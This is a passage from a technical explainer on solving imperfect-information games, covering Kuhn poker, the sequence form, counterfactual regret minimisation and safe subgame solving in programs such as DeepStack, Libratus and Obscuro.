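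The recipe can fail when a player forgets their own earlier choices. In Strass's example, a player first chooses L or R, and later chooses A or B without remembering the first choice. A mixed strategy can play "L, then B" with probability 2/5 and "R, then A" with probability 3/5. A behaviour strategy that matches the separate frequencies plays L with probability 2/5 and A with probability 3/5, so it plays "L, then A" 24% of the time, which the mixed strategy never does. A behaviour strategy can avoid "L, then A" only by never playing L or never playing A.

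The failure is reversed for the driver. He has a chance of getting home only if he tosses a separate coin at each junction, and no mixed strategy can imitate those tosses.

Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who discover some of the possible acts only during play. Such a player can't choose among all whole strategies at the start, because some contain acts she has never thought of. A mixture over the strategies she can conceive of still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided she never invents false memories to explain how she reached her current position.

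### The sequence form

Behaviour strategies need only one probability per act, but they make the payoff awkward. If the first player checks the king, the opponent bets with the queen and the first player calls, the first player wins two chips. This deal has probability 1/6, so the line of play contributes

1/6 × 2 × Pr(check) × Pr(call) × Pr(opponent bets)

to the expected payoff. Two of the first player's own probabilities appear multiplied together, as in the driver's 4p − 3p², so the payoff isn't linear in them.

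The remedy is to treat the product as a single unknown. The *realisation weight* of a sequence, written x(sequence), is the probability that the player makes all the choices in it, given that the game offers the chance to make them. For a first player with the king, the weights must satisfy

x(bet) + x(check) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

and none may be negative. The second equation belongs to the information set where the player has checked the king and met a bet. The weight that arrives there divides between folding and calling. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.6 for betting, 0.4 for checking, 0.1 for checking then folding and 0.3 for checking then calling. With perfect recall, any weights that satisfy these equations come from some behaviour strategy, and the recipe above recovers it by division.

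The line of play now contributes 1/6 × 2 × x(check, call) × y(bet), where y stands for the opponent's weights. Each of the 30 ways the game can end contributes one such term, with one weight from each player. The terms add up to an expected payoff of xᵀAy, where A is a 13-by-13 table with 30 non-zero entries. This payoff is linear in either player's weights when the other's are fixed.

The first player wants the x whose worst case over y is best. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, sets out how to find it. With x fixed, the opponent minimises a linear function under linear constraints. That is a *linear program*, and every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. The dual here is a maximisation, so it merges with the first player's own maximisation into one program:

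maximise v₀

subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0, and Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx

The system Ex = e contains the first player's equations, including one that gives the empty sequence weight 1. F is the corresponding matrix for the opponent. The list v contains v₀, the payoff the first player can guarantee, and the contribution of each of the opponent's information sets to that guarantee.

The inequalities stop each contribution from exceeding what the first player gets when the opponent picks the most damaging act. Where the opponent holds the queen and faces a bet, they are

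v ≤ 1/6 × [x(bet jack) + x(bet king)]

v ≤ 1/6 × [2x(bet king) − 2x(bet jack)]

for folding and calling respectively. The two right-hand sides are equal when x(bet jack) is a third of x(bet king), which is the bluffing rule again. The program finds this rule by adjusting the jack and the king together.

For Kuhn poker, the linear program has 20 unknowns, seven equations and 13 inequalities, not counting the requirement that weights not be negative. In general, the size of such a program is proportional to the size of the game tree. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so a computer can find an optimal whole strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree, however many strategies there are.

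The idea first appeared in a Soviet paper, Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), which English-speaking game theorists overlooked for decades. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found a polynomial-time method independently, using weights for one player but whole strategies for the other. Von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) used weights for both players, which gives the compact program above.

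### The solution

The first player has a range of optimal strategies, one for each α between 0 and 1/3. The second player has only one.

| Card | First player's opening | First player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call with probability α + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
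| King | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

The case α = 0, where the first player never opens with a bet, is the easiest to check. With the jack, the first player loses one chip whichever card the opponent has. With the queen, the first player wins 2/3 of a chip on average against the jack and loses 4/3 against the king. With the king, the first player wins 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen. The six deals are equally likely and their results add up to −1/3, so the game is worth −1/18 of a chip to the first player, a loss of about 5.6 chips per hundred hands. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

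The game has a range of solutions only because the bet equals the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start. When Kuhn made the bet b smaller than the ante a, the first player's only optimal strategy was to bet the king every time and bluff with probability b / (2a + b). When the bet was between one and two times the ante, the first player never bluffed and never opened with a bet on the king. When it was exactly twice the ante, neither player had an advantage.

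### How far the method reaches

The linear program requires two players with exactly opposed interests. If their interests only partly conflict, the sequence form still describes the equilibria compactly, and *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2000) uses it to trace a path to one of them. But no known polynomial-time method always finds an equilibrium in such games, and the equilibrium found may be poor for both players. Perfect recall is also required. Without it, the problem is NP-hard and the best probabilities can be irrational.

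A player who has seen a card can't save much work by solving only the part of the game that is still possible. A tiger hunter who hears one growl can drop every plan for the other, but a first player holding the jack still needs to know how often they would bet with the king, because the opponent's reply depends on that frequency.

The main limit is the size of the tree, which grows with the square of the number of cards but, like the painting owner's tree, exponentially with the length of play. In 1997, Koller and Avi Pfeffer used the sequence form to solve poker games with up to 140,000 points in the tree, and later programs reached about a million. Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm later solved Rhode Island Hold'em, which has 3.1 billion points, but they first had to shrink the tree by merging equivalent situations. Larger games generally require iterative methods, which gradually improve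 a strategy without writing out the linear program.

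## Limit Texas hold 'em: computing a whole strategy one decision at a time

Heads-up limit Texas hold 'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Two players each get two private cards, up to five shared cards are dealt face up, and the players bet in four rounds, with fixed bet sizes and a limit on raises. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, which form 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Even if each set offered only two actions, the number of possible pairs of pure strategies, one for each player, would have about 96 trillion digits.

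The linear program that solves Kuhn poker grows with the size of the tree, so it is impractical here too. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer wrote that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* a strategy so close to optimal that a lifetime of play could not reveal the difference.

They used a variant of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR starts with any strategy for each player and plays the two against each other many times. After each iteration, it adjusts the probabilities at every information set separately.

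### Regret matching

The *regret* of an act is how much more the player would have earned so far by always choosing it than by doing what they actually did. *Regret matching* picks among the acts with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no act has positive regret, it picks among all the acts with equal probability.

Suppose the regret totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding. The player then calls with probability 3/4, raises with probability 1/4 and never folds. In the next iteration, calling is worth −2, raising 2 and folding 0. The player's mixture is worth ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1, so the new regrets are −1, 3 and 1. The totals become 2, 4 and −1, and the player calls a third of the time and raises two-thirds of the time.

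A player could apply this rule to whole strategies, but would have to store a regret for each one. CFR stores only one regret for each act at each information set.

### Counterfactual value

For an act a at an information set I, CFR adds the following to the total regret after each iteration:

r(I, a) = w(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)]

Here u(I, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking act a at I, if both players follow their current strategies afterwards. The value u(I) is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the player's current probabilities of taking each act at I. The weight w(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's acts would lead to I if the player always chose the acts that lead there. The product w(I) × u(I) is the *counterfactual value* of the information set.

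As an example of the rule, take the first player's jack in Kuhn poker. This player is dealt the jack a third of the time, so w is 1/3. Suppose both players start by choosing each act with probability ½.

| Iteration | Probability of betting the jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
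| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 3/8 | | | | |

Bluffing does well in the first iteration because the opponent folds half the time, even with a king. The first player therefore always bluffs in the second iteration. But the opponent now calls with a queen or a king, so every bluff loses two chips. In the third iteration, the first player bluffs 3/8 of the time.

The weight w leaves out the probabilities of the player's own actions. In the second iteration, the first player bets all three cards, so it never has to reply to a bet after checking. If w included the player's probability of checking, it would be zero for those replies, and the player would learn nothing about them. Checking might then continue to look bad only because the player hadn't worked out how to play afterward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason for the weighting, which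 is that it keeps updates going at information sets the player rarely visits.

### Why the average strategy matters

The current strategies may never settle down, so CFR outputs the average over all iterations. The first player bets the jack with probability 1/2, then 1, then 3/8, which averages 5/8. Later decisions need more care, because the player doesn't reach them equally often in every iteration. Facing a bet after checking the jack, the first player calls half the time in the first iteration and never in the third. The right average is

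(½ × ½ + 0 × 0 + ⅝ × 0) / (½ + 0 + ⅝) = 2/9

where the first number in each product is the probability of having checked. The result is the same as picking one of the three iterations at random and following its strategy for a whole hand. This is the conversion from a mixed strategy to a behaviour strategy that Kuhn's theorem provides.

With enough iterations, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. Suppose the first player earned g per hand on average, and each player's average regret is below ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than g + ε per hand against the opponent's average strategy. By the same argument applied to the opponent, the first player's average strategy guarantees at least g − ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε per hand by switching from their average strategy. This argument works only for two players with exactly opposed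 interests, because it requires the opponent's gain to be the first player's loss.

### Adding up the local regrets

All this concerns the regret for whole strategies, whereas CFR keeps track of regrets at single information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the former can't exceed the sum of the latter:

total regret ≤ Σ_I max(0, highest regret of any act at I)

To see why, suppose the player switches to the fixed strategy that would have done best in hindsight, one information set at a time, from the opening decisions down the tree. When the player switches at I, they already use the new strategy above I and still use the old one below it. The gain from switching at I is therefore the regret of the new act there, multiplied by the probability that the player's own new acts lead to I. That probability is at most 1, so each gain is no greater than the corresponding term in the sum.

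The proof needs perfect recall, which guarantees that only one sequence of the player's own acts leads to I. The numbered copies show what can go wrong without it. Suppose AB pays $12, BA pays $10, and the copies play BA in every iteration. Changing either entry alone would earn nothing, so neither entry has positive regret. But AB would have earned $2 more each time, so the total regret is positive while the sum of the local regrets is zero.

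With regret matching at every information set, a player's average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of acts at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations. For the first player in Kuhn poker, the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, so a guarantee of 0.01 chips takes about 11.5 million iterations. CFR usually converges much faster than that in practice. Farina, in *Learning in extensive-form games*, states the theorem without reference to regret matching: any learning rule will do if its regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations.

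Each local calculation resembles updateful choice. On any one iteration, the weight w(I) does not change the ranking of the acts at I, as in the tiger problem. The weight matters when regrets from different iterations are added together. An iteration in which the opponent would rarely have led the player to I counts for less, as it would in a calculation made before the deal.

CFR also revisits the decision with the jack after the opponent has responded to how the player plays the king. Bluffing and checking tied for the updateful player, so nothing corrected how often it bluffed. Under CFR, if the player bluffs too often, the opponent learns to call more, which raises the player's regret for not checking. These repeated corrections replace the comparison of whole strategies, but they require work on every information set, including those that a player who had seen the jack could ignore.

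### Solving limit hold 'em

Merging symmetric cases, such as hands that differ only in their suits, leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets in limit hold 'em. A plain table of regrets and average strategies for all of them would take 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues compressed the data and used a faster variant called CFR+, which the programmer Oskari Tammelin described in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) lists three changes that CFR+ makes to the original method.

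CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration. In the example with calling, raising and folding, the total for folding would have been 0 instead of −2, so the new regret of 1 would have raised it to 1 and the player would have folded one time in seven. If an act with a total of −1,000 starts gaining 1 per iteration, the original rule keeps it out of use for a thousand iterations, while CFR+ brings it back at once.

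With the other two changes, the players take turns updating, so each responds to the other's newest strategy, and the average gives iteration t a weight of t, which reduces the influence of poor early play. After 1,000 iterations, the first 100 make up about 1% of the average instead of 10%.

The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. Bowling and colleagues divided the game into 110,565 parts and kept the data on the machines' disks, where it took up 10.9 terabytes. One pass through the whole game took 61 minutes on average. They stopped after 1,579 passes, which took 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core. They also computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was worse than the current one.

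The general bound is too loose to be useful after so few iterations, so Bowling and colleagues directly measured the strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much less than the value of the game it earns against an opponent who knows it and responds optimally. It was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the game's unit of stakes).

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls a game *essentially solved* if a lifetime of play couldn't show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect. The lifetime is that of an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and never makes a mistake, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Multiplying by 1.64, the usual factor for 95% confidence,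 gives a threshold of about 1.05 thousandths. The strategy's average loss per hand to this opponent is just below the threshold, so it would have more than one chance in 20 of finishing the lifetime ahead.

The solution also settled some arguments among players. The dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. On the first action of the game, the dealer should almost always raise or fold, and the computed strategy calls only 0.06% of the time. The strategy also plays more hands than most people do when it isn't the dealer. Other equilibria may differ on such details.

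### Faster variants

*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced Discounted CFR, one version of which beat CFR+ in every game tested. The paper showed that CFR+ does poorly when some acts are very bad mistakes. Suppose three acts are worth 1, 0 and −1,000,000, and the player starts by choosing among them at random. The first iteration gives each of the two better acts a regret of about 333,333. The regret of the act worth 0 then falls by at most 1 per iteration, so the player needs more than 300,000 iterations to stop using it. Discounted CFR shortens this delay by giving less weight to early iterations.

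*Predictive CFR+*, from 2021, adds a guess at the next regrets before choosing the probabilities. It is the fastest method on most standard test games, but in one game with three acts per player its error shrinks no faster than 1/√T. In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) traced this to the stored regrets, which can shrink. When they are small, each new regret changes the probabilities a lot, so the opponent's guesses become less accurate.

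Their own variant, IREG-PRM+, keeps the overall size of the totals from shrinking. They proved that its error falls as 1/T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many iterations instead of a hundred. For games with several decisions in a row, the proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own actions leave all of that player's decision points reachable. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium, but a game where good players never make certain bets may not. The guarantee also contains constants that depend on the game and could be very large. In experiments, IREG-PRM+ performed about as well as predictive CFR+ or better, though each iteration took longer. No method was best on every game.

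Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated the search for variants in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The variant it found had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations. Li and colleagues then made a simpler version that kept only three features: predicting the next regrets, forgetting negative regrets almost immediately, and leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average. On the four games used in the search, the simpler version was typically about six times as exploitable as the full one. On the other 14, it was typically about a quarter less exploitable, so much of what they removed had only fitted the original four.

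Having the players take turns often makes CFR ten to a hundred times faster, as Li and Huang (2026) note in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, but theory still doesn't explain why. A common explanation is that a player who sees the opponent's newest strategy has, in effect, a perfect prediction. Li and Huang tested this by comparing two procedures that both use this information. One adds it to the stored regrets, as happens when players take turns, and the other uses it for a single choice and then drops it. On a family of small games, the second procedure's final error was between 5 and 154 times as large as the first's, so the explanation failed, as did the standard versions of three others they tested.

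### Games too large for a full pass

Every pass in the limit hold 'em computation covered the whole tree. One way to avoid this is to sample. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* describes one version that draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random, and another that follows a single play of the game. Regrets from unlikely branches are given more weight when those branches are sampled, so the totals are right on average. The estimates are noisy and the method needs more iterations, but each iteration takes far less computation. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy-CFR*, instead postpone updates that can wait. In each iteration, their method visits a number of information sets proportional to the square root of the total, with almost the same guarantee. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports running CFR 80 times faster on graphics processors.

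Another way is to solve a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, that treats similar situations as one. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible cards at each betting round into ten groups by strength, which reduced limit hold 'em to 57 million information sets. They also sampled the cards, so each iteration visited only 18,496 of the simplified game's 1.65 trillion states. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

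That figure assumes an opponent confined to the same ten groups. An opponent who can tell the merged hands apart may win much more, and in 2007 nobody could calculate how much. In matches of the full game, the program with ten groups beat a program with five groups by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) replaces the tables with neural networks, which can learn which situations are similar.

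Poker programmers have often used CFR where its guarantees don't hold. With three players, low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to an equilibrium, but a program built with CFR won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Other programmers let the simplified player forget which groups its earlier cards belonged to, and use the memory saved to describe its current cards in more detail. Bowling and colleagues call such abstractions powerful but unsound, because without perfect recall the local regrets no longer limit the total regret.

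## Recomputing a strategy in the middle of a game

Bowling and colleagues could solve limit hold 'em because their computers could go through the whole game many times. Heads-up no-limit hold 'em, in which the players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to visit even once. Programs for such games usually start from a rough blueprint, as in Hanabi, and refine it during play for the situation they have reached. A *subgame* is the part of the game that remains after the events both players have seen.

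Chess programs can plan from the current position because both players see it. When some information is hidden, refining a subgame in isolation can make the whole strategy much worse.

### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small zero-sum game. A fair coin is tossed, and only player 1 sees how it lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling is worth 0.5 to player 1 if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right.

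Suppose player 1 always plays on. Player 2 then learns nothing from the move, thinks heads and tails equally likely, and expects 0 from either guess, so always guessing heads looks as good as any other strategy. But a player 1 who expects this can sell the coin for 0.5 whenever it lands heads and play on to win 1 whenever it lands tails, for an average of 0.75.

If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, playing on is worth 1 − 2q to player 1 with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Player 2 can remove any gain from playing on by making sure that

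1 − 2q ≤ 0.5 and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.5

The first condition requires q to be at least ¼ and the second requires it to be at most ¼. Player 2 should therefore guess heads exactly a quarter of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of 0.

If tails sold for 0.5 and heads for −0.5, the right frequency would be three-quarters. Everything after player 1 plays on would be the same, so player 2 can't find the right frequency from the subgame alone. The same problem arose with the jack in Kuhn poker.

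### Giving the opponent a way out

The obvious way to refine a subgame is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, use Bayes' rule to compute the probabilities of the hidden cards, and solve the rest of the game with those probabilities. Researchers call this *unsafe* re-solving because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) presents a safe method. The player solves a modified subgame, called a *gadget game*. At the start, an opponent with private hand h can either enter the subgame or leave at once with a payoff v(h), which is the most the opponent could get in the subgame with that hand if the player kept to the blueprint. The starting probabilities in the gadget game depend on the cards and the player's own earlier actions, but not on the opponent's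 earlier actions, so the player doesn't have to assume anything about them.

The opponent can always get v(h) by leaving. The player can always hold the opponent to v(h) by following the blueprint. In an equilibrium of the gadget game, the opponent therefore gets exactly v(h), and so, for every hand h,

value of entering with h ≤ v(h)

Whatever hand the opponent holds, the new strategy gives them no more than the blueprint did, so they gain nothing by changing their earlier play to reach this subgame. The whole strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint. This guarantee requires an exact solution to the gadget game. If the solution or the values v(h) are slightly off, exploitability can rise by an amount that depends on the errors.

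If player 2 starts with the best strategy in the coin game, v is 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. Player 1 can sell at these same prices, so the gadget game is the same as the coin game, and solving it gives q = ¼ again.

Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory. A program can throw away its strategy for a subgame, keep only the values v(h), and rebuild an equally safe strategy when needed. Cutting a trillion-state game halfway down leaves pieces with only about a million states each.

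### Improving on a poor blueprint

The gadget game rules out strategies that are worse than the blueprint, but it doesn't always produce a better one. Brown and Sandholm give player 2 a third option in the coin game, to forfeit, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. The blueprint in their example has player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and forfeit a quarter of the time, even though forfeiting is always a mistake. Against this blueprint, playing on is worth 0 for player 1 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The blueprint has player 1 play on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails, so by Bayes' rule the chance of heads is 60% when player 1 plays on.

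| Player 2's method | Frequency of guessing heads | Most player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | ½, with some forfeits | 0.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | always | 0.75 |
| Safe re-solving, without forfeits | anything from ½ to ¾ | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maximum margin | ⅝ | 0.375 |
| Reach solving with maximum margin | ½ | 0.25 |
| Best possible | ¼ | 0 |

Safe re-solving accepts any strategy that holds player 1 to at most 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The blueprint meets these limits, so the solver may return it unchanged, including its forfeits.

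*Maximum-margin* solving has a stricter goal, which is to make the smallest margin as large as possible. The margin for a hand is how much the new strategy lowers the opponent's value for that hand. At q = ⅝, player 1 gets −¼ with heads and ¼ with tails, each ¼ less than before.

But player 2 doesn't need to worry as much about heads, because player 1 can sell heads for 0.5, while playing on against the blueprint is worth only 0. A player 1 who plays on with heads therefore gives up 0.5, which Brown and Sandholm call a *gift*. *Reach* solving adds the gift to the limit for heads, raising it from 0 to 0.5. Player 2 can then concentrate on tails, and the best average for player 1 falls to 0.25. In hold 'em, the same adjustment stops a program from protecting itself against hands that a sensible opponent would have folded at the start, such as a two and a seven of different suits.

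A player must not use the full gift in more than one subgame. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public coin toss sends both players to one of two identical subgames, where player 2 makes the guess. The blueprint guesses heads half the time in both. If player 2 changes its strategy only in the first subgame, it can safely guess tails every time there. Playing on with heads is then worth 1 in the first subgame and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5, which is no better than selling. But if player 2 would reason the same way in the second subgame, playing on with heads is worth 1, more than selling. So although player 2 will reach only one of the subgames, it has to choose as if it were applying the same procedure in both. Brown and Sandholm divide the gift between the subgames so that the total is no more than what the opponent gave up.

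*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) showed that ordinary safe re-solving can outperform maximum-margin solving, which many researchers had believed was strictly better. In the coin game, safe re-solving may return q = ½, which is better than the ⅝ that maximum-margin solving always chooses. The gadget game often has infinitely many equilibria, which can perform very differently in the full game. The paper's method selects better ones by requiring the opponent to take each of the extra choices with at least a tiny probability. Forfeiting then reduces the payoff with every hand, so the solver avoids it. In standard test games, this sometimes cut exploitability by more than half compared with the usual solvers, while adding little computation and keeping the safety guarantee.

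### Estimated values

The limits v(h) come from the opponent's best response to the blueprint, so a weak blueprint makes them too generous. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried replacing them with estimates of what the opponent would get against good play. A rough model can give good estimates even when its strategies are poor. In a cut-down version of hold 'em, they solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game. The resulting strategies for the two players could lose 112 and 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, but the abstraction's estimate of the second player's advantage was 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37.

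If the values are only estimates, the new strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. But if every estimate is within Δ of the right value, maximum-margin solving produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one the player could reach by changing only the subgames. This theorem covers games like poker, in which all the players' actions are public. If player 2 in the coin game used 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, it would guess heads 30% of the time and player 1 could average 0.05. The theorem allows up to 0.2, because each estimate is off by 0.1.

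Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The next table gives their results for one of these games, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. One blueprint sorted the possible hands after the first shared cards into 200 groups, and the other sorted them into 30,000.

| Method | 200 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 41.4 |
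| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 396.8 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 23.1 |
| Maximum margin | 134.7 | 19.5 |
| Reach solving with maximum margin | 134.0 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving with estimates | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| Reach solving with estimates and an allowance for their errors | 49.3 | 9.8 |

Unsafe re-solving did well with the poor blueprint but made the good one almost ten times as exploitable. A program usually can't predict which will happen, because it can't measure its exploitability in a large game. Reach solving helped little by itself in this game because 1,755 sets of shared cards could follow the first round, and the safe rule divides each gift among all of them.

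### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs beat professional players at heads-up no-limit hold 'em within a few months of each other. Earlier programs had relied mainly on abstractions, and one of them, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 0.091 big blinds per hand.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that never stores a strategy for the whole game. Each time it acts, it solves a gadget game for the current situation, makes one move, and discards the strategy. It carries forward only two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each of the 1,326 hands it might hold. The other gives a limit on the opponent's value for each hand the opponent might hold.

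After DeepStack acts, it updates the first list by Bayes' rule and replaces the second with the values it just computed for that act. When new shared cards appear, it removes the hands that are now impossible and replaces the second list with the values it computed for those cards. When the opponent acts, it changes neither list. An updateful player would treat a large bet as evidence about the opponent's cards. DeepStack instead looks for a reply that keeps every possible hand within its limit, whatever the opponent's reasons for betting.

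Like a player in Kuhn poker, DeepStack has to calculate what it would do with hands it doesn't hold. It can leave out other betting sequences and other shared cards, since the limits contain the information it needs about them. A player can therefore plan from its present branch and still follow a good strategy for the whole game, as long as it keeps the opponent within the values that strategy allows. The player needs a first set of values to do this, which DeepStack computes by running its solver from the start of the game.

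Solving to the end of a hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that point. These values depend on how both players would have acted with each hand, so the networks take both players' probabilities as inputs. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. They proved that if the networks' error is below ε and each solve runs T iterations of CFR, the exploitability is less than

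k₁ε + k₂ / √T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, the program that played the matches considered only a few bet sizes, which Moravčík and colleagues say voids the guarantee. This cut each solve to about 10 million decision points and less than five seconds.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. A test for simple ways to exploit a program showed that four leading abstraction-based programs could lose more than 3,000 thousandths per hand. The same test revealed no way to exploit DeepStack, though a more sophisticated one might.

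Libratus keeps a blueprint that is detailed for the first two betting rounds, and it usually follows the blueprint there (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*). From the third round on, it solves each subgame in real time and uses the blueprint only to estimate the opponent's values. If the opponent makes a bet that Libratus's model doesn't contain, such as $150 when the model has only $100 and $200, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes the bet. It sets the limit for each hand at the value of the best bet already in the model, so that the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unusual amount. Repeating this as the hand goes on is called *nested* solving. In tests on smaller games, nested solving was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to the nearest amount in the model.

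In January 2017, Libratus beat four specialists in the heads-up game by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Each night it computed replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day. Re-solving seems to have contributed a lot. Against the previous leading program, the unrefined blueprint lost by 8 thousandths (±15), while the full program won by 63 (±28).

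Libratus didn't have a full guarantee either. It used estimated values, and according to a note in Brown and Sandholm's paper on the match, it used unsafe re-solving once per hand, when play first reached the third round, because this performed well there and needed less stored information.

### Public belief states

Before either program existed, researchers studying teams that can't communicate had found a way to treat hidden information as part of a position. They used a *public belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden facts, based on what everyone has observed and on everyone's strategies. The coordinator in the team problems keeps such a belief. In the coin game, once player 1 has played on, the public belief state is the probability of heads. It is 50% if player 1 always plays on and 60% if player 1 follows the blueprint in the example above.

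*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) presents ReBeL, a program that uses public belief states. Much like the best chess and Go programs, ReBeL learns by playing against itself and searches ahead during play. It learns from the public belief states that come up in its own games, while DeepStack's designers had to choose the situations on which to train its networks. In two-player zero-sum games, ReBeL's method provably approaches an equilibrium.

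The computation needed grows with the amount of hidden information. Two hold 'em players can have about 1.6 million different pairs of hands, which a computer can easily list. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, which is manageable. But safe re-solving also requires the positions that the opponent might consider possible in each of those, then the positions that the player might consider possible in each of *those*, and so on. The full set can contain 10¹⁸ positions. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example of two positions that look unrelated but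 are linked by nine levels of "I think that you think".

Their program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short by ignoring a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. The player can still bluff, because the tree keeps positions that the opponent might mistake for the real one. Zhang and Sandholm's *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) introduced an earlier version of the method, which held the player's own strategy fixed in positions the player had ruled out. Obscuro recalculates it there too.

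Obscuro has no blueprint. On each move, it samples up to a few hundred possible positions and adds them to the part of the tree it kept from the previous move. It then alternates between solving this tree with a variant of CFR and adding new positions, which it evaluates with an ordinary chess engine.

The method has no general guarantee, because the discarded positions may matter to the decision, but it works very well in practice. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player and lost four. It also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It ran on consumer hardware.

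Obscuro also departs from theory in how it chooses a move. It picks from at most three of the most probable moves rather than following the computed probabilities exactly, and it randomises only when its new strategy appears to guarantee at least the payoff expected before the turn. Obscuro scored 70% against a version without this restriction, even though being more predictable should make a player easier to exploit. That version didn't try to learn and exploit Obscuro's habits, so the result doesn't show how Obscuro would do against an opponent that did.

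### One more step of learning

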